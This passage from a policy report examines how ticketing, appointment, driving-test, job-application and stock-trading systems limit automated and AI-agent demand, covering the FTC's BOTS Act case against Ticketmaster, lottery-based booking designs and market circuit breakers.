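The FTC responds that in a resale, the buyer pays Ticketmaster, receives the ticket from Ticketmaster and never learns who held it before. Ticketmaster also cancels the original ticket and issues a new one, which makes it hard to argue that the company never possesses the tickets it delivers. The FTC also argues that if (B) covered only the scalper who bought the ticket, the words about control and knowledge would be almost pointless, because buyers always control and know about their own purchases.

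The argument from the wording is weaker than the one from the reissued ticket, because those words would still have a use if (B) did not cover marketplaces. They would apply, for instance, to a second broker who bought tickets from the first knowing how they had been obtained, or to a manager who let employees do the circumventing.

In a public comment in July 2025, two months before the lawsuit, Live Nation urged the FTC to enforce (B) against other resale platforms that ignored signs of unlawful buying. The comment does not help Live Nation's case, though it does not settle what the Act means. It also shows that a large operator may welcome a duty to police brokers as long as the duty falls on its competitors.

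Live Nation next argues that if Ticketmaster let brokers exceed the limits, as the FTC alleges, the brokers had no need to circumvent anything. The FTC replies that the Act protects *posted* limits, even if the seller secretly tolerates breaches of them. It points out that US copyright law defines circumvention as getting past a control "without the authority of the copyright owner", and that Congress put no such words in the BOTS Act. The FTC's reading makes more sense, because otherwise a ticket seller could advertise a strict limit to fans and privately exempt its best customers without anyone breaking the law.

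The Maryland ruling supports the same conclusion. Two days later, the FTC (2026) filed a notice of supplemental authority in the California case, presumably to bring the ruling to the judge's attention. The ruling does not bind a court in California.

Live Nation's argument that exceeding a limit is not in itself circumvention is stronger. The Act requires someone to get around a *technological control*, and a rule on a web page is not one. The FTC says the menu that stops at eight tickets is such a control, and that a broker gets around it every time he opens another account. This seems weak, since the broker still stays within the menu's limit on each account. False names, hidden internet addresses and SIM boxes are better examples of circumvention, because they defeat controls meant to detect when one person owns many accounts.

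This reflects a disagreement about the ticket limit, which Live Nation says applies per account and the FTC treats as a cap on what one buyer may have. Under a limit of four tickets per account, a broker with 277 accounts could buy 1,108 tickets without exceeding it. Ticketmaster's own terms support the FTC's reading, because they forbid people to use several accounts to get past a limit.

Finally, Live Nation says it could be liable only if it knew, or should have known, that a *specific* ticket came from circumvention. It cites a copyright case in which an estimate that 75% to 80% of YouTube streams contained copyrighted material was not enough to show knowledge. The FTC objects that such rulings applied other laws and came after the parties had gathered evidence. The FTC also argues that it doesn't need to prove knowledge, because the ability to control the purchases is enough and Live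 Nation has not denied having it.

The comparison with YouTube is not very close. A copyright owner may have permitted any given video, so a high overall rate of infringement is weak evidence that a particular video infringes. But if one buyer gets 1,530 tickets from the original sale of a concert with a limit of four, at least 1,526 of them are over the limit. That does not prove how the buyer got them, and Live Nation maintains that there can be lawful reasons for holding so many. Still, the platform has a strong reason to investigate before reselling them.

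In February, Bloomberg Law's *Dual Ticketmaster Cases Signal an Integrated Enforcement Model* (2026) reported that seven senators had filed a brief supporting the FTC. Live Nation calls the lawsuit "agency overreach" and says the FTC had never used the Act against a ticket issuer or a platform.

### The ruling of September 2026 and the filings since

On 28 September 2026 the California court refused to dismiss the case. *Live Nation Can't Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge found the FTC had plausibly alleged that Ticketmaster did not enforce its own resale policies. *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the BOTS Act claim survived intact and that the case now moves to discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Ticketmaster said it still expected the lawsuit to fail.

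To let that claim survive, the judge must have thought it at least plausible that Ticketmaster sells resale tickets within the meaning of (B), and that brokers got them by circumventing its controls. As in Maryland, the ruling is not a finding that any of this happened.

In mid-October, Live Nation responded in court that the FTC was attacking it "for not perfectly blocking all ticket purchase abuse" (Eslinger, 2026, *Live Nation Says FTC Twists BOTS Act To Target Ticketmaster*). It also objected that the FTC was punishing Ticketmaster for what scalpers do (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). On 19 November, the FTC answered that Live Nation could not escape the case by blaming unnamed scalpers and bot operators (Bolado, 2026, *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers*).

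The word "perfectly" makes the FTC's case sound broader than it is. The FTC alleges that Ticketmaster knew who the brokers were, had the means to stop them and decided not to, rather than that it made an honest effort and missed a few. If the documents support this allegation, a court could rule against Ticketmaster without deciding how much effort the law would demand of an operator that tried and partly failed. If they instead show that Ticketmaster tried to stop the brokers but struggled to do so, the court would have to decide that question.

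### Should it be unlawful to leave a limit unenforced?

Even a complete victory for the FTC under (B) would not create a general duty to enforce purchase limits, because the liability comes from reselling the tickets. A ticket seller with no resale business could ignore the same violations without breaking (B), since nobody has yet obtained a ticket unlawfully when the seller first sells it. Ticketmaster could comply by enforcing its limits or by ending resale for brokers. The brokers would then take their tickets to other marketplaces, which have no control over Ticketmaster's sales and know less about them.

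Ticketmaster could also drop its posted limits, which would leave no controls enforcing them for anyone to circumvent. The Act could therefore discourage operators from setting limits, much as the Prodigy ruling discouraged online services from monitoring messages. Artists provide some protection against this because they ask for the limits, which are written into their contracts with Ticketmaster. Clinics and shops have no comparable third party asking for limits.

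The FTC's second legal theory does not depend on resale. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, and Ticketmaster told buyers that an event had a "strict" limit and that multiple purchases were forbidden. The FTC says those statements were false if Ticketmaster routinely let brokers exceed the limit. Live Nation replies that the statements could not have changed what fans did, because fans could not buy tickets at the original price anywhere else. The FTC answers that artists relied on the limits when they agreed to sell through Ticketmaster, and that fans might not have wasted their time on a sale where brokers were bound to get the tickets.

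This theory could apply to any operator that publishes a limit, including one that sells to personal agents. But it requires the operator to be honest about the limit, not to throttle. An operator could comply by replacing "strict limit" with "we may cancel excess orders" and enforcing the limit no more than before.

Stronger liability would bring back the problem of overblocking. When Ticketmaster cancels an order for a sold-out concert, it can resell the seats within minutes, so a mistaken cancellation costs it almost nothing, while the fan loses the concert and perhaps the price of a hotel. If Ticketmaster also faced a possible fine of $53,088, its safest policy would be to cancel anything that looked odd, such as four orders from one student residence. Live Nation and the FTC argue about the brokers the controls missed, but neither says how many fans the controls stopped by mistake. A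 rule that made Ticketmaster liable for ignoring brokers it had already identified would avoid much of this problem, because it would not reward cancelling orders on weak suspicion.

Blackburn and Luján have proposed a more modest duty in the MAIN Event Ticketing Act, which they introduced in 2023 and again in 2025. It would require online ticket sellers to report to the FTC any successful attacks on their controls. The FTC would then learn of circumvention from the company best placed to detect it. A report would also be evidence that the seller knew the tickets had been obtained by circumvention, so reselling them would be hard to defend under (B).

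However, a seller can report only what it finds, so one that earns money from brokers would have a new reason not to look unless the law also required it to check. For example, the law could require the seller to count, after each major sale, the tickets bought by accounts that acted together.

### A hundred thousand agents that obey the limit

In a hypothetical sale, an arena has 20,000 seats and a limit of four tickets per person. When sales open, 100,000 personal agents each try to buy two. Every agent works for a different fan, uses that fan's real account and waits in the queue. The first 10,000 agents buy all the seats while fans without agents are still looking at the seating plan.

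Nobody has violated (A). Under the Maryland ruling, a violation requires someone to circumvent a control, whether or not they used software, and these agents passed through the controls as any customer would. One group of people was allegedly behind Key Investment's 49 accounts, but here each account belongs to a different fan, so even a large number of them together doesn't breach the limit.

(B) does not apply either, even if the tickets go straight to resale, because the FTC's theory depends on tickets bought in violation of (A), and none were. Suppose half of the successful fans told their agents to buy two tickets and sell them if the price doubled. Once it did, 10,000 seats, half the arena, would appear on the resale market at twice the original price. Fans would face much the same prices as if a scalper had bought those seats, but Ticketmaster could lawfully collect its second fee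 on every one, even knowing exactly what had happened.

An agent might, however, violate (A) if it solves a puzzle that Ticketmaster added to keep programs out. Live Nation points to a Senate report that listed CAPTCHAs and virtual queues among the controls Congress had in mind. But the puzzle would have to enforce a posted limit or a rule about order, and a simple ban on agents is arguably neither. If a ban did count, a fan who wanted two seats for her family could end up with unlawfully obtained tickets, and it is unclear whether she or the developer would be the "person" who circumvented the control.

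So whether the same purchase is legal could depend on which controls the operator chooses to install. That gives the operator considerable power over other companies' agents. Computer-access law, which is at issue between Amazon and Perplexity, also gives operators considerable power over those agents.

Controls designed for scalpers could also block these fans. If one developer runs all 100,000 agents on its own servers, their requests may come from a small group of internet addresses at the same moment. That is the sort of pattern TicketCounter is designed to detect, so Ticketmaster might block them all. The developer could get around the block by sending each request through a different address, but the FTC cites the same technique as circumvention in the Key Investment case. Even a developer trying to restore access for innocent customers would be taking a legal risk. It would be better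 for each agent to show which account holder it acts for, so that Ticketmaster could apply the limit to people rather than to shared addresses.

That would still not help fans without agents. If Ticketmaster lowered the limit from four tickets to one, the seats would go to the fastest 20,000 agents instead of the fastest 10,000. To change that, Ticketmaster would have to stop rewarding speed, perhaps by drawing lots among everyone who asked for tickets during the first hour, and the BOTS Act does not require it to.

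## Appointments and job applications: changing the rules that reward speed and volume

Public offices that give out appointments online have the same scalping problem as Ticketmaster, and economists have designed a detailed lottery system for them. The work began with the German Foreign Office. During the Syrian war, its consulate in Beirut offered free visa interviews on a booking site, and they were taken almost as soon as they appeared. Scalpers were selling appointments at German consulates for up to $500, and many people on the official list never turned up.

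### Why first come, first served rewards the fastest software

The Foreign Office asked a group of economists for help. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019; revised version published in the *American Economic Review*, 2021) explains how the scalpers worked. The site was first come, first served, like the clinic's, so software that watched it all day beat any person to a slot.

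The consulates asked for a name with each booking and checked it at the interview, but scalpers could still resell slots because a cancelled slot went straight back on the site. A scalper could book every slot under invented names, find a customer, cancel one of the bookings and rebook that slot in the customer's name before anyone else saw it. The slots he failed to sell became no-shows.

The Foreign Office delayed putting cancelled slots back, added appointments, outsourced some of the work and gave out some slots by email, but scalpers were still active in 2019. Delay doesn't help much, because the scalpers' software is still first when the slot reappears. Releasing slots at secret times may even help scalpers, since only they are always watching. Hakimov and colleagues also considered a deposit that applicants would get back if they turned up. They expect it to stop some scalping, but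 when enough people are desperate for a slot, a scalper can raise his price to cover the deposits he loses.

### Collecting requests and drawing lots

Their alternative, now usually called the batch system, has four steps.

1. The office accepts requests for a fixed period, such as a day. Each person may make one, in the name they will have to prove at the appointment.
2. When the period ends, everyone gets a slot if there are enough. Otherwise the office draws lots.
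3. A cancelled slot goes into the next day's draw instead of back on the site.
4. Anyone who lost can enter again the next day.

A scalper can still win slots under invented names but can no longer transfer them to customers. A customer who pays the scalper to enter their real name has no better chance than one who enters directly. If 400 people want 100 slots, each has a 25% chance either way.

The system needs both the draw and the block on transfers. If the office blocked transfers but kept first come, first served, people would hire the scalper to book quickly in their own names. If it drew lots but let anyone use a winning slot, the scalper would enter thousands of invented names, win nearly all the slots and sell them.

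A scalper could still flood the draw with invented names out of spite because nobody hired him. Suppose five people want four slots, so each has an 80% chance. If he enters 10,000 names, each person's chance falls to about 0.04%. Someone might pay him not to do it, but Hakimov and colleagues calculate that he could expect only about one such customer, because a single payment protects everyone else too, and one fee is unlikely to cover his costs. A small charge for each entry would remove the threat. Hakimov and colleagues assume that the scalper wants money, however, so their argument is less reassuring about someone who just wants to wreck the draw.

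They tested the system in a Berlin laboratory with 240 participants in groups of six, each with one scalper and five people who might want an appointment. Every round had four slots and either three or five people seeking them. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to each seeker. The scalper paid 150 points to enter the market and then named a price. Over 40 rounds, the groups switched between the two booking systems. The table gives the results from the second time each group faced each condition, when participants had some experience.

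| Booking system | People seeking four slots | Scalpers who entered | Seekers' average payoff, adjusted for the number of slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 37 points |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | 55 points |
| Batch | 5 | 20.5% | 69 points |
| Batch | 3 | 7.5% | 74 points |

Scalpers profited only under first come, first served with five seekers, earning an average of 22.8 points a round. In the batch system they lost money and most stopped trying. When demand was high, both systems filled around 90% of slots, so the seekers' gain came mainly from not paying the scalper.

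The experiment is good evidence that people recognize when a scalper's offer has become worthless. It doesn't show that a real office can enforce the rules, because the laboratory software gave the scalper first pick in one system and blocked transfers in the other. Under first come, first served, the slots also went more often to the people who valued them most, since they were more willing to pay. That is a poor argument for selling visa interviews to refugees, but a random draw gives someone with an urgent need no priority over someone with a mild preference.

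France has a similar problem with the appointments foreigners need at its prefectures, the local offices of the state. The French policy institute IPP (2021) proposed the batch system for these appointments. The system would be harder to use for concerts. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) reports that it is unlikely to work where checking everyone's identity at the door is too burdensome.

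### A draw at the clinic, with and without extra accounts

Suppose the clinic collects requests for ten cancelled slots until six in the evening, and 200 patients want one. Each has a 5% chance in the draw. If an agent sends a thousand requests, only one counts, so its user has the same chance as a patient who telephoned at lunchtime. Agents have no reason to check every 30 seconds, and the overload disappears without anyone having to detect or block them.

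Now suppose one agent opens 19 extra accounts in invented names and the clinic doesn't notice. The agent holds 20 of the 219 entries. Its chance of winning at least one slot rises to about 62%, while every other patient's falls to 4.6%. If all 200 agents do the same, there are 4,000 entries and each patient is back at roughly 5%, but the agents are now competing to open accounts instead of to be fastest.

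The clinic can prevent this fairly easily because it already has a record for each patient. It can allow one entry per record and ask for a date of birth at the desk. An office that deals with strangers would need something like a passport number. It would then have to collect sensitive data and turn away people whose papers are missing or out of date. Some of the people who most need an appointment at a prefecture or consulate need it to get or renew those papers.

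A draw also takes time. If someone cancels an 11 a.m. appointment at 9 a.m., a draw held that evening would be too late to fill it. The clinic could give same-day slots to whoever asks first, but agents would then race for them. A draw would also give patients less control over the date, although Hakimov and colleagues suggest letting people rank the slots they would accept and using the draw to decide whose ranking counts first.

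A more serious problem is that some patients will keep losing. With a 5% chance each day, about 36% of patients would still have no appointment after 20 draws. Hakimov and colleagues suggest extra lottery tickets for people who have waited longest or whose need is urgent. This helps, but an agent will enter every evening, while a patient without one may forget. Entering is also free, so all 20,000 patients' agents might enter every day in case a slot is useful. The chance would then fall to 1 in 2,000, and a patient in pain would be competing with thousands of people who wanted a routine check-up a week sooner.

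Registering once would deal with the forgetting. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) describes a system in which people sign up, wait for an invitation and then choose a slot. British Columbia and Singapore used versions of it for COVID-19 vaccinations. The operator invites only a few people at a time, so speed can put someone ahead of only those few. According to one account from Singapore, separating registration from booking avoided surges on the site.

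But registration doesn't stop people from joining a waiting list just in case. Hakimov and colleagues mention Stockholm's list for rented flats, where the wait has reached 20 years and parents sign up newborn babies. An agent could sign its user up for every list in the country. Vaccination was easier because the authorities could call people by age and nobody needed priority more than once.

### Britain's driving tests

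The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the practical driving test in England, Scotland and Wales, allocates tests first come, first served and tries to police the booking system. It releases most slots at 6 a.m. on Mondays, up to 24 weeks ahead, and charges £62 for a weekday test.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) found that the average wait had risen from about five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. By then, 70% of the permanent test centres were at the 24-week maximum. The pandemic had prevented about 1.1 million tests, demand then rose, and the agency had only 83 more examiners than in February 2021. Bots did not cause the shortage, but the shortage made a slot worth far more than its price, and learners were paying up to £500 for one. In a government call for evidence, 31% of those who answered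 the question said they had used a reseller. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a call, so the true share may be lower.

Resellers were able to exploit the site because DVSA did not check that the person making a booking was the learner whose licence number appeared on it, and because instructors could swap slots between learners. Swaps let an instructor give an early test to the pupil who was most ready, but they also made slots easy to sell. The number of swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests. Some learners' licence numbers were used in more than 100 swaps, at times without the learner's knowledge.

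Traffic through the bot protection on DVSA's booking site rose from about 10 million requests a day in September 2024 to about 50 million a day in September 2025, or roughly 10,000 requests for each test DVSA conducts. The booking system is almost 18 years old, and the load makes it unstable at peak times. Bot developers got around one key protective measure within a day. DVSA closed 880 business accounts in the first nine months of 2025, but it can't say how many of the roughly 11,600 remaining accounts are reselling tests, or whether the closures made any difference.

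In an earlier parliamentary answer, republished on Parallel Parliament, a minister said that traffic from apps and bots had dropped significantly after DVSA tightened registration and cut the number of permitted changes from ten to six, but the drop clearly did not last.

In 2026 the government changed the rules instead of only strengthening the defences. According to the official guidance, *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, they came in three stages:

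- Since 31 March, a learner can change a booking only twice, and a swap counts as a change.
- Since 12 May, only the learner can book or manage the test. Booking one for somebody else is against the law, and learners may not use services that scan the site for free slots.
- Since 9 June, a learner can move a test only to one of the three centres nearest to the current booking, or back to the original one.

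The last rule addresses a habit the shortage had created, in which learners booked any slot they could find and tried to move it later. In September 2025, people with tests booked in Inverness lived an average of 133 kilometres away.

These rules make slots harder to transfer, but the fastest request still wins. Hakimov and colleagues predict that people will then hire fast bookers to reserve slots in the customers' names. DVSA tries to prevent this by banning such services. Yet a program can complete the declaration that the learner-only rule relies on, which DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* describes as a box to tick on the website.

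Cancellations leave another gap in the rules. DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) confirms that a learner who has used both changes can cancel, book again and get two more. Cancelled slots also go back on the site for anyone to book. A reseller with fast software and a stock of real learners' licence numbers could still try to cancel a test in one name and rebook the slot in another, as the scalpers did in Beirut.

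Waits have fallen since the rules changed. DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) reports that the number of centres showing a 24-week wait fell from 182 on 30 March to 143 on 27 July. In October, *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (Jervis, 2026) credited the improvement to the roughly 2.16 million tests conducted over the past year. That is about 18% more than in the financial year 2024–25, and the increase could shorten waits even if resellers carried on as before. Nobody has published an estimate that separates the effect of the new rules from that of the extra tests.

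The official measure makes it even harder to tell, because it records the first week in which at least 10% of slots are free, not how long people waited. The National Audit Office notes that if DVSA let people book only 18 weeks ahead, the reported wait would fall from 22 weeks to 18 without anyone getting a test sooner. DVSA has since begun to publish better figures for each centre. Nation.Cymru's *Learners face driving test postcode lottery across Wales* reports from these figures that the median wait in August ranged from 5.4 weeks in Llanelli to 14 in Newtown. In Aberystwyth the median was 10.6 weeks, but a third of tests took place more than 21 weeks after booking.

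The new rules also restrict people who were doing no harm. An honest instructor can no longer give a test slot to the pupil who is ready for it. Anyone helping a learner to book must now be with them, so a parent can no longer do it from another town. Cancellation finders that only sent an alert and left the learner to book are now off limits too. The same ban on scanning seems to cover a personal agent that checks for one learner with that learner's permission.

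A draw might allow DVSA to be more lenient about who submits a booking request. It already permits only one booking per licence number, and learners have to show their licence at the test. If it collected requests until Monday evening and then drew lots, it wouldn't matter whether a mother, an instructor or an agent had entered the learner's number, provided the slot stayed with that learner. DVSA would have to end swaps, because otherwise a winner could sell an early date by swapping it for a late one. It would also learn from the draw how many people want a test each week. At present it counts only those who manage to book, and estimates that another 680,000 people hold a valid theory pass but have no booking.

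Learners would still wait, since a draw would not create more tests. DVSA's *New driving test booking service* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in the agency's planned replacement for the site, which the National Audit Office estimates will cost £181 million over its lifetime.

### Restaurant tables in New York

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, targets resale directly. It bars third-party reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. It doesn't regulate how restaurants release their tables or stop diners from using software to book for themselves.

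The Act therefore does not help a restaurant if diners' own agents book every table at midnight, just as the BOTS Act does not stop fans' agents that obey the ticket limit. The restaurant could hold a draw, but it may prefer to keep tables for regulars, and few diners would welcome an identity check when they arrive. It could also charge a deposit, which discourages people from booking three restaurants and choosing one on the night.

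### Why everyone sends more job applications

In job applications, volume helps more than speed. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, there are 100 openings, and each employer has time to read 50 applications. If everyone applies for five jobs, each opening gets 50 applications on average and employers can read them all. Someone who applies for 50 jobs instead gets almost ten times as many applications read, so each person has a reason to apply for more. But if everyone applies for 50, each opening gets 500 applications and the employer reads one in ten. Each person still has only five applications read on average, despite doing ten times the work.

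Unlike the clinic's slots, the jobs are not interchangeable. An employer who reads 50 of 500 applications at random will probably miss the best candidate. It also can't tell who really wants the job, because an application is no longer much evidence of interest. The job site is best placed to see this happening, since it can count the applications each person sends and each opening receives. But if it charges employers by the application, it has a reason not to intervene.

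With AI, each extra job application takes less effort. *Employers Are Buried in A.I.-Generated Résumés* (Kessler, *New York Times*, 2025) reported that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier. AI can't account for all of that rise, because a weaker job market also makes people apply more.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) provides more direct evidence from an online labour platform that introduced a tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access to the tool sent letters that matched the job posts more closely, and they got more replies. But the link between a well-matched letter and a reply weakened by 51% once the tool was available, and employers began to rely more on work histories. So each worker had a reason to use the tool, even though its use made everyone's letters less informative.

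In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from Freelancer.com to simulate hiring when written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before AI, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real letters still reveal something. Employers' move to work histories would help experienced workers but hurt beginners, who have less to show.

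### Capping applications and rationing signals

Horton and Vasserman (2021), in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, tested a limit on applications in an online labour market. Randomly chosen openings stopped accepting applications after receiving a set number, though the employer could lift the limit with one click. Openings with the limit received 11% fewer applications. Employers were still about as likely to hire someone, and the matches seemed just as good, so job-seekers had been spending effort on applications that made no detectable difference.

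The one-click exception leaves the decision with the employer, who knows whether it needs more candidates. A hospital looking for a rare specialist can keep the posting open, while a café with 200 applicants can let it close. The site doesn't have to guess the right number of applicants for each job, and an employer that asks for more applications has to review them.

However, this kind of limit could bring back the race for speed if applicants use personal agents. If an opening closes after 50 applications, agents that watch the site will send all 50 in the first few seconds, and someone who spends an evening on a careful letter will find the opening closed. Horton and Vasserman's experiment predates such agents, so it does not show how the limit would work with them. The site could accept applications for a week and then draw 50 for the employer to read, but that would exclude good candidates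 at random.

Limiting how many applications each person can send avoids the race. LinkedIn limits how many quick applications a member can send per day, and Google accepts no more than three applications from one person in 30 days. Research funding has the same problem. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after some had sent more than 40 in a single round, apparently with the help of AI. Identity splitting is harder for grants than on an open job site, because a grant application names a real researcher and an institution that answers for them.

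Another option is to let people apply as widely as they like but limit how many applications they can mark as preferred. American medical graduates apply to hospital training programmes (residencies), and many apply to dozens. In 2021 the ear, nose and throat specialty gave each applicant five signals to send to the programmes they most wanted. *The Otolaryngology Residency Program Preference Signaling Experience* (Pletcher and colleagues, 2022) found that applicants got interviews from 58% of the programmes they signalled and 14% of the others.

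Much of that gap could exist without signals, because applicants tend to choose programmes where they have a good chance. Pletcher and colleagues therefore asked which programme each applicant would have signalled next. The interview rate at those programmes was 23%, a fairer comparison that still leaves a large difference. An AI that writes fifty letters, each calling a different hospital the applicant's first choice, still can't produce a sixth signal. The signals worked partly because applicants used a central system under their real names. On a job site where anyone can open a second account, signals would soon lose their value.

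Limits and signals are hardest on people who need many tries. A weaker candidate with a 2% chance of an offer from each application has about a 64% chance of at least one offer from 50 applications, but only 18% from ten. A strong candidate with a 20% chance per application still has an 89% chance with ten. If the limit applied to everyone, each application would face less competition and both candidates' chances would be somewhat higher, but the weaker candidate would still have more to lose from a wasted application. People changing careers, returning from prison or applying from abroad often can't tell in advance which employers will consider them, so they find out by applying widely.

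## Stock exchanges and brokers: circuit breakers and order limits

Unlike job sites, which can choose whether to limit applications, US stockbrokers and exchanges must control trading by law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, and SEC-approved rules require exchanges to stop trading when prices move too far. Such a mechanism is usually called a circuit breaker, an automatic pause or slowdown that starts when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. Because programs now send most orders, these rules are the fullest existing example of a duty to throttle automated customers.

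### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint investigation by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

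Most of these programs were doing what their owners had built them to do. (One trader that day was breaking the law. Navinder Sarao, working from London, placed large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists still dispute how much he contributed.)

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell about 9%, then rebounded within minutes. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, later summarised the day. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price, but some of the others traded for a penny.

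The fall in futures ended after a five-second pause in trading. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contracts trade, stopped trading because the price was dropping too fast. When trading resumed, buyers appeared. One episode isn't enough to prove that the pause brought them, but the pause did very little harm to the people waiting to trade.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading. Its first threshold, a 10% fall, did not apply after 2:30 p.m., and the crash began at 2:32.

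American share trading now has three layers of protection.

| Layer | Who sets the threshold | What happens at the threshold | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order limits | Each broker, for each customer and for itself | The broker's software rejects the order | The customer's exposure falls, or the broker raises the limit |
| Price bands on one stock | The exchanges jointly, with SEC approval | Trades outside the band cannot happen; if the price sticks at the edge for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses it for five minutes | An auction on that exchange |
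| Market-wide halts | The exchanges jointly, with SEC approval | A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes; a fall of 20% ends the day | An auction for each stock, on the next trading day after a 20% fall |

### Order limits and Knight Capital

The SEC proposed the first layer in January 2010, before the crash, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It adopted the proposal that November as Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers' programs trade through them.

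The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to set a credit or capital limit for each customer in advance, and to reject any order that would take the customer's total above it. Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million and a program that sends orders of $20,000. The first 500 orders go through and the broker rejects the 501st, although it is no different from the others. In the clinic example, it seemed odd to blame the 6,001st agent because the first 6,000 belonged to other people. Here one customer sent all 501 orders, so it is not unfair to reject the last one.

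The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. It chooses the limits, which need only be "appropriate". It cannot delegate the financial controls, but it may delegate some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff allow this only if that customer is better placed to run the checks and is not trading for its own account. The first broker remains responsible for any checks it delegates, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

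The duty also extends to the people who write trading programs. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the brokers' self-regulatory body, cites a requirement that staff who design or significantly modify trading algorithms register with FINRA. Developers of AI agents have no equivalent registration requirement.

Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in American shares, had these controls in name only, and on 1 August 2012 they failed to stop a software error. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven servers but missed the eighth. Orders that reached the eighth server activated an old program, which kept trading because it no longer tracked when a customer had received all the shares. The SEC later found that Knight had sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes it traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

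Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nobody had connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. In October 2013 the SEC fined the firm $12 million, the first penalty under the market access rule. The fine was less than 3% of the loss, so it is unlikely to be the main reason brokers now test their software. A broker pays for most of the damage when its own program malfunctions, so the legal duty matters more for damage that falls on others. FINRA's *Market Access* lists other traders and the stability of the financial system among the things the rule protects.

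But a broker can see only its own customers. If 50 brokers each have 100 customers who decide to sell at the same moment, all 5,000 can pass their brokers' checks and the market still falls. Only a measure that covers the whole market can detect the combined selling.

### Price bands on single stocks

After the flash crash, the exchanges first paused individual stocks during extreme price moves, then replaced those pauses with price bands, known as limit up–limit down (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market*, 2019). Unlike a pause, which begins after the price has moved, a band prevents a trade at a penny from happening.

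According to the exchanges' website for the LULD Plan, each stock's price band is based on its average price over the past five minutes. For large companies whose shares cost more than $3, the band runs from 5% below that average to 5% above it, so a stock averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. For most smaller companies, the band is 10% each way. The shared data feeds, which combine prices from all the exchanges, recalculate the bands as the average moves, so a stock can still lose half its value in a day if it falls in steps.

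If sellers are offering at the bottom of the band and no buyer takes the shares within 15 seconds, the pause begins. The exchange can extend it for another five minutes. The bands for large companies double in width for the last 25 minutes of the day, when many funds have to trade.

The bands were tested hardest on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, an average of 2.7 each. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by comparing the two, but that morning many of the underlying shares had not opened or were paused. Unable to value the funds, traders withdrew, and fund prices repeatedly fell to the limits of their bands. Investors who had standing instructions to sell if the price dropped sold far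 below what the baskets were worth.

Each pause worked as the rule intended, but together they made the funds harder to price. The exchanges later changed how a stock reopens, and a commentary in the trade publication Markets Media predicted that the change would reduce repeated pauses. By March 2020, some exchanges delayed a fund's reopening when the auction price looked too far off. The MWCB Working Group found that funds on those exchanges were less likely to be paused again than funds on an exchange without the delay. This supports the prediction, but only tentatively, because the funds on each exchange were different.

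### Halts for the whole market

The oldest of the three layers dates from the crash of October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. The following year, the exchanges agreed to halt trading if the Dow fell 250 points (then 12%) and again if it fell 400 points (19%). Share prices rose but the thresholds stayed the same, so by 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but on 27 October 1997 a 4.5% fall still stopped the market. When trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and trading ended for the day.

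Almost everyone thought the 1997 trading halt was unnecessary. The exchanges replaced their point thresholds with percentages (10%, 20% and 30%) in 1998, and lowered them to today's 7%, 13% and 20% after the 2010 flash crash. A clinic that wrote a fixed limit of 200 requests a second into a rule would likewise find the limit too low once it bought a faster server.

Market-wide trading halts start automatically. The shared feed compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close every second and sends a message when the index is down 7%, and each exchange then halts trading in its own stocks. The halts at 7% and 13% can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. These rules produced no halts until March 2020, when the pandemic led to four halts within ten days.

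| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
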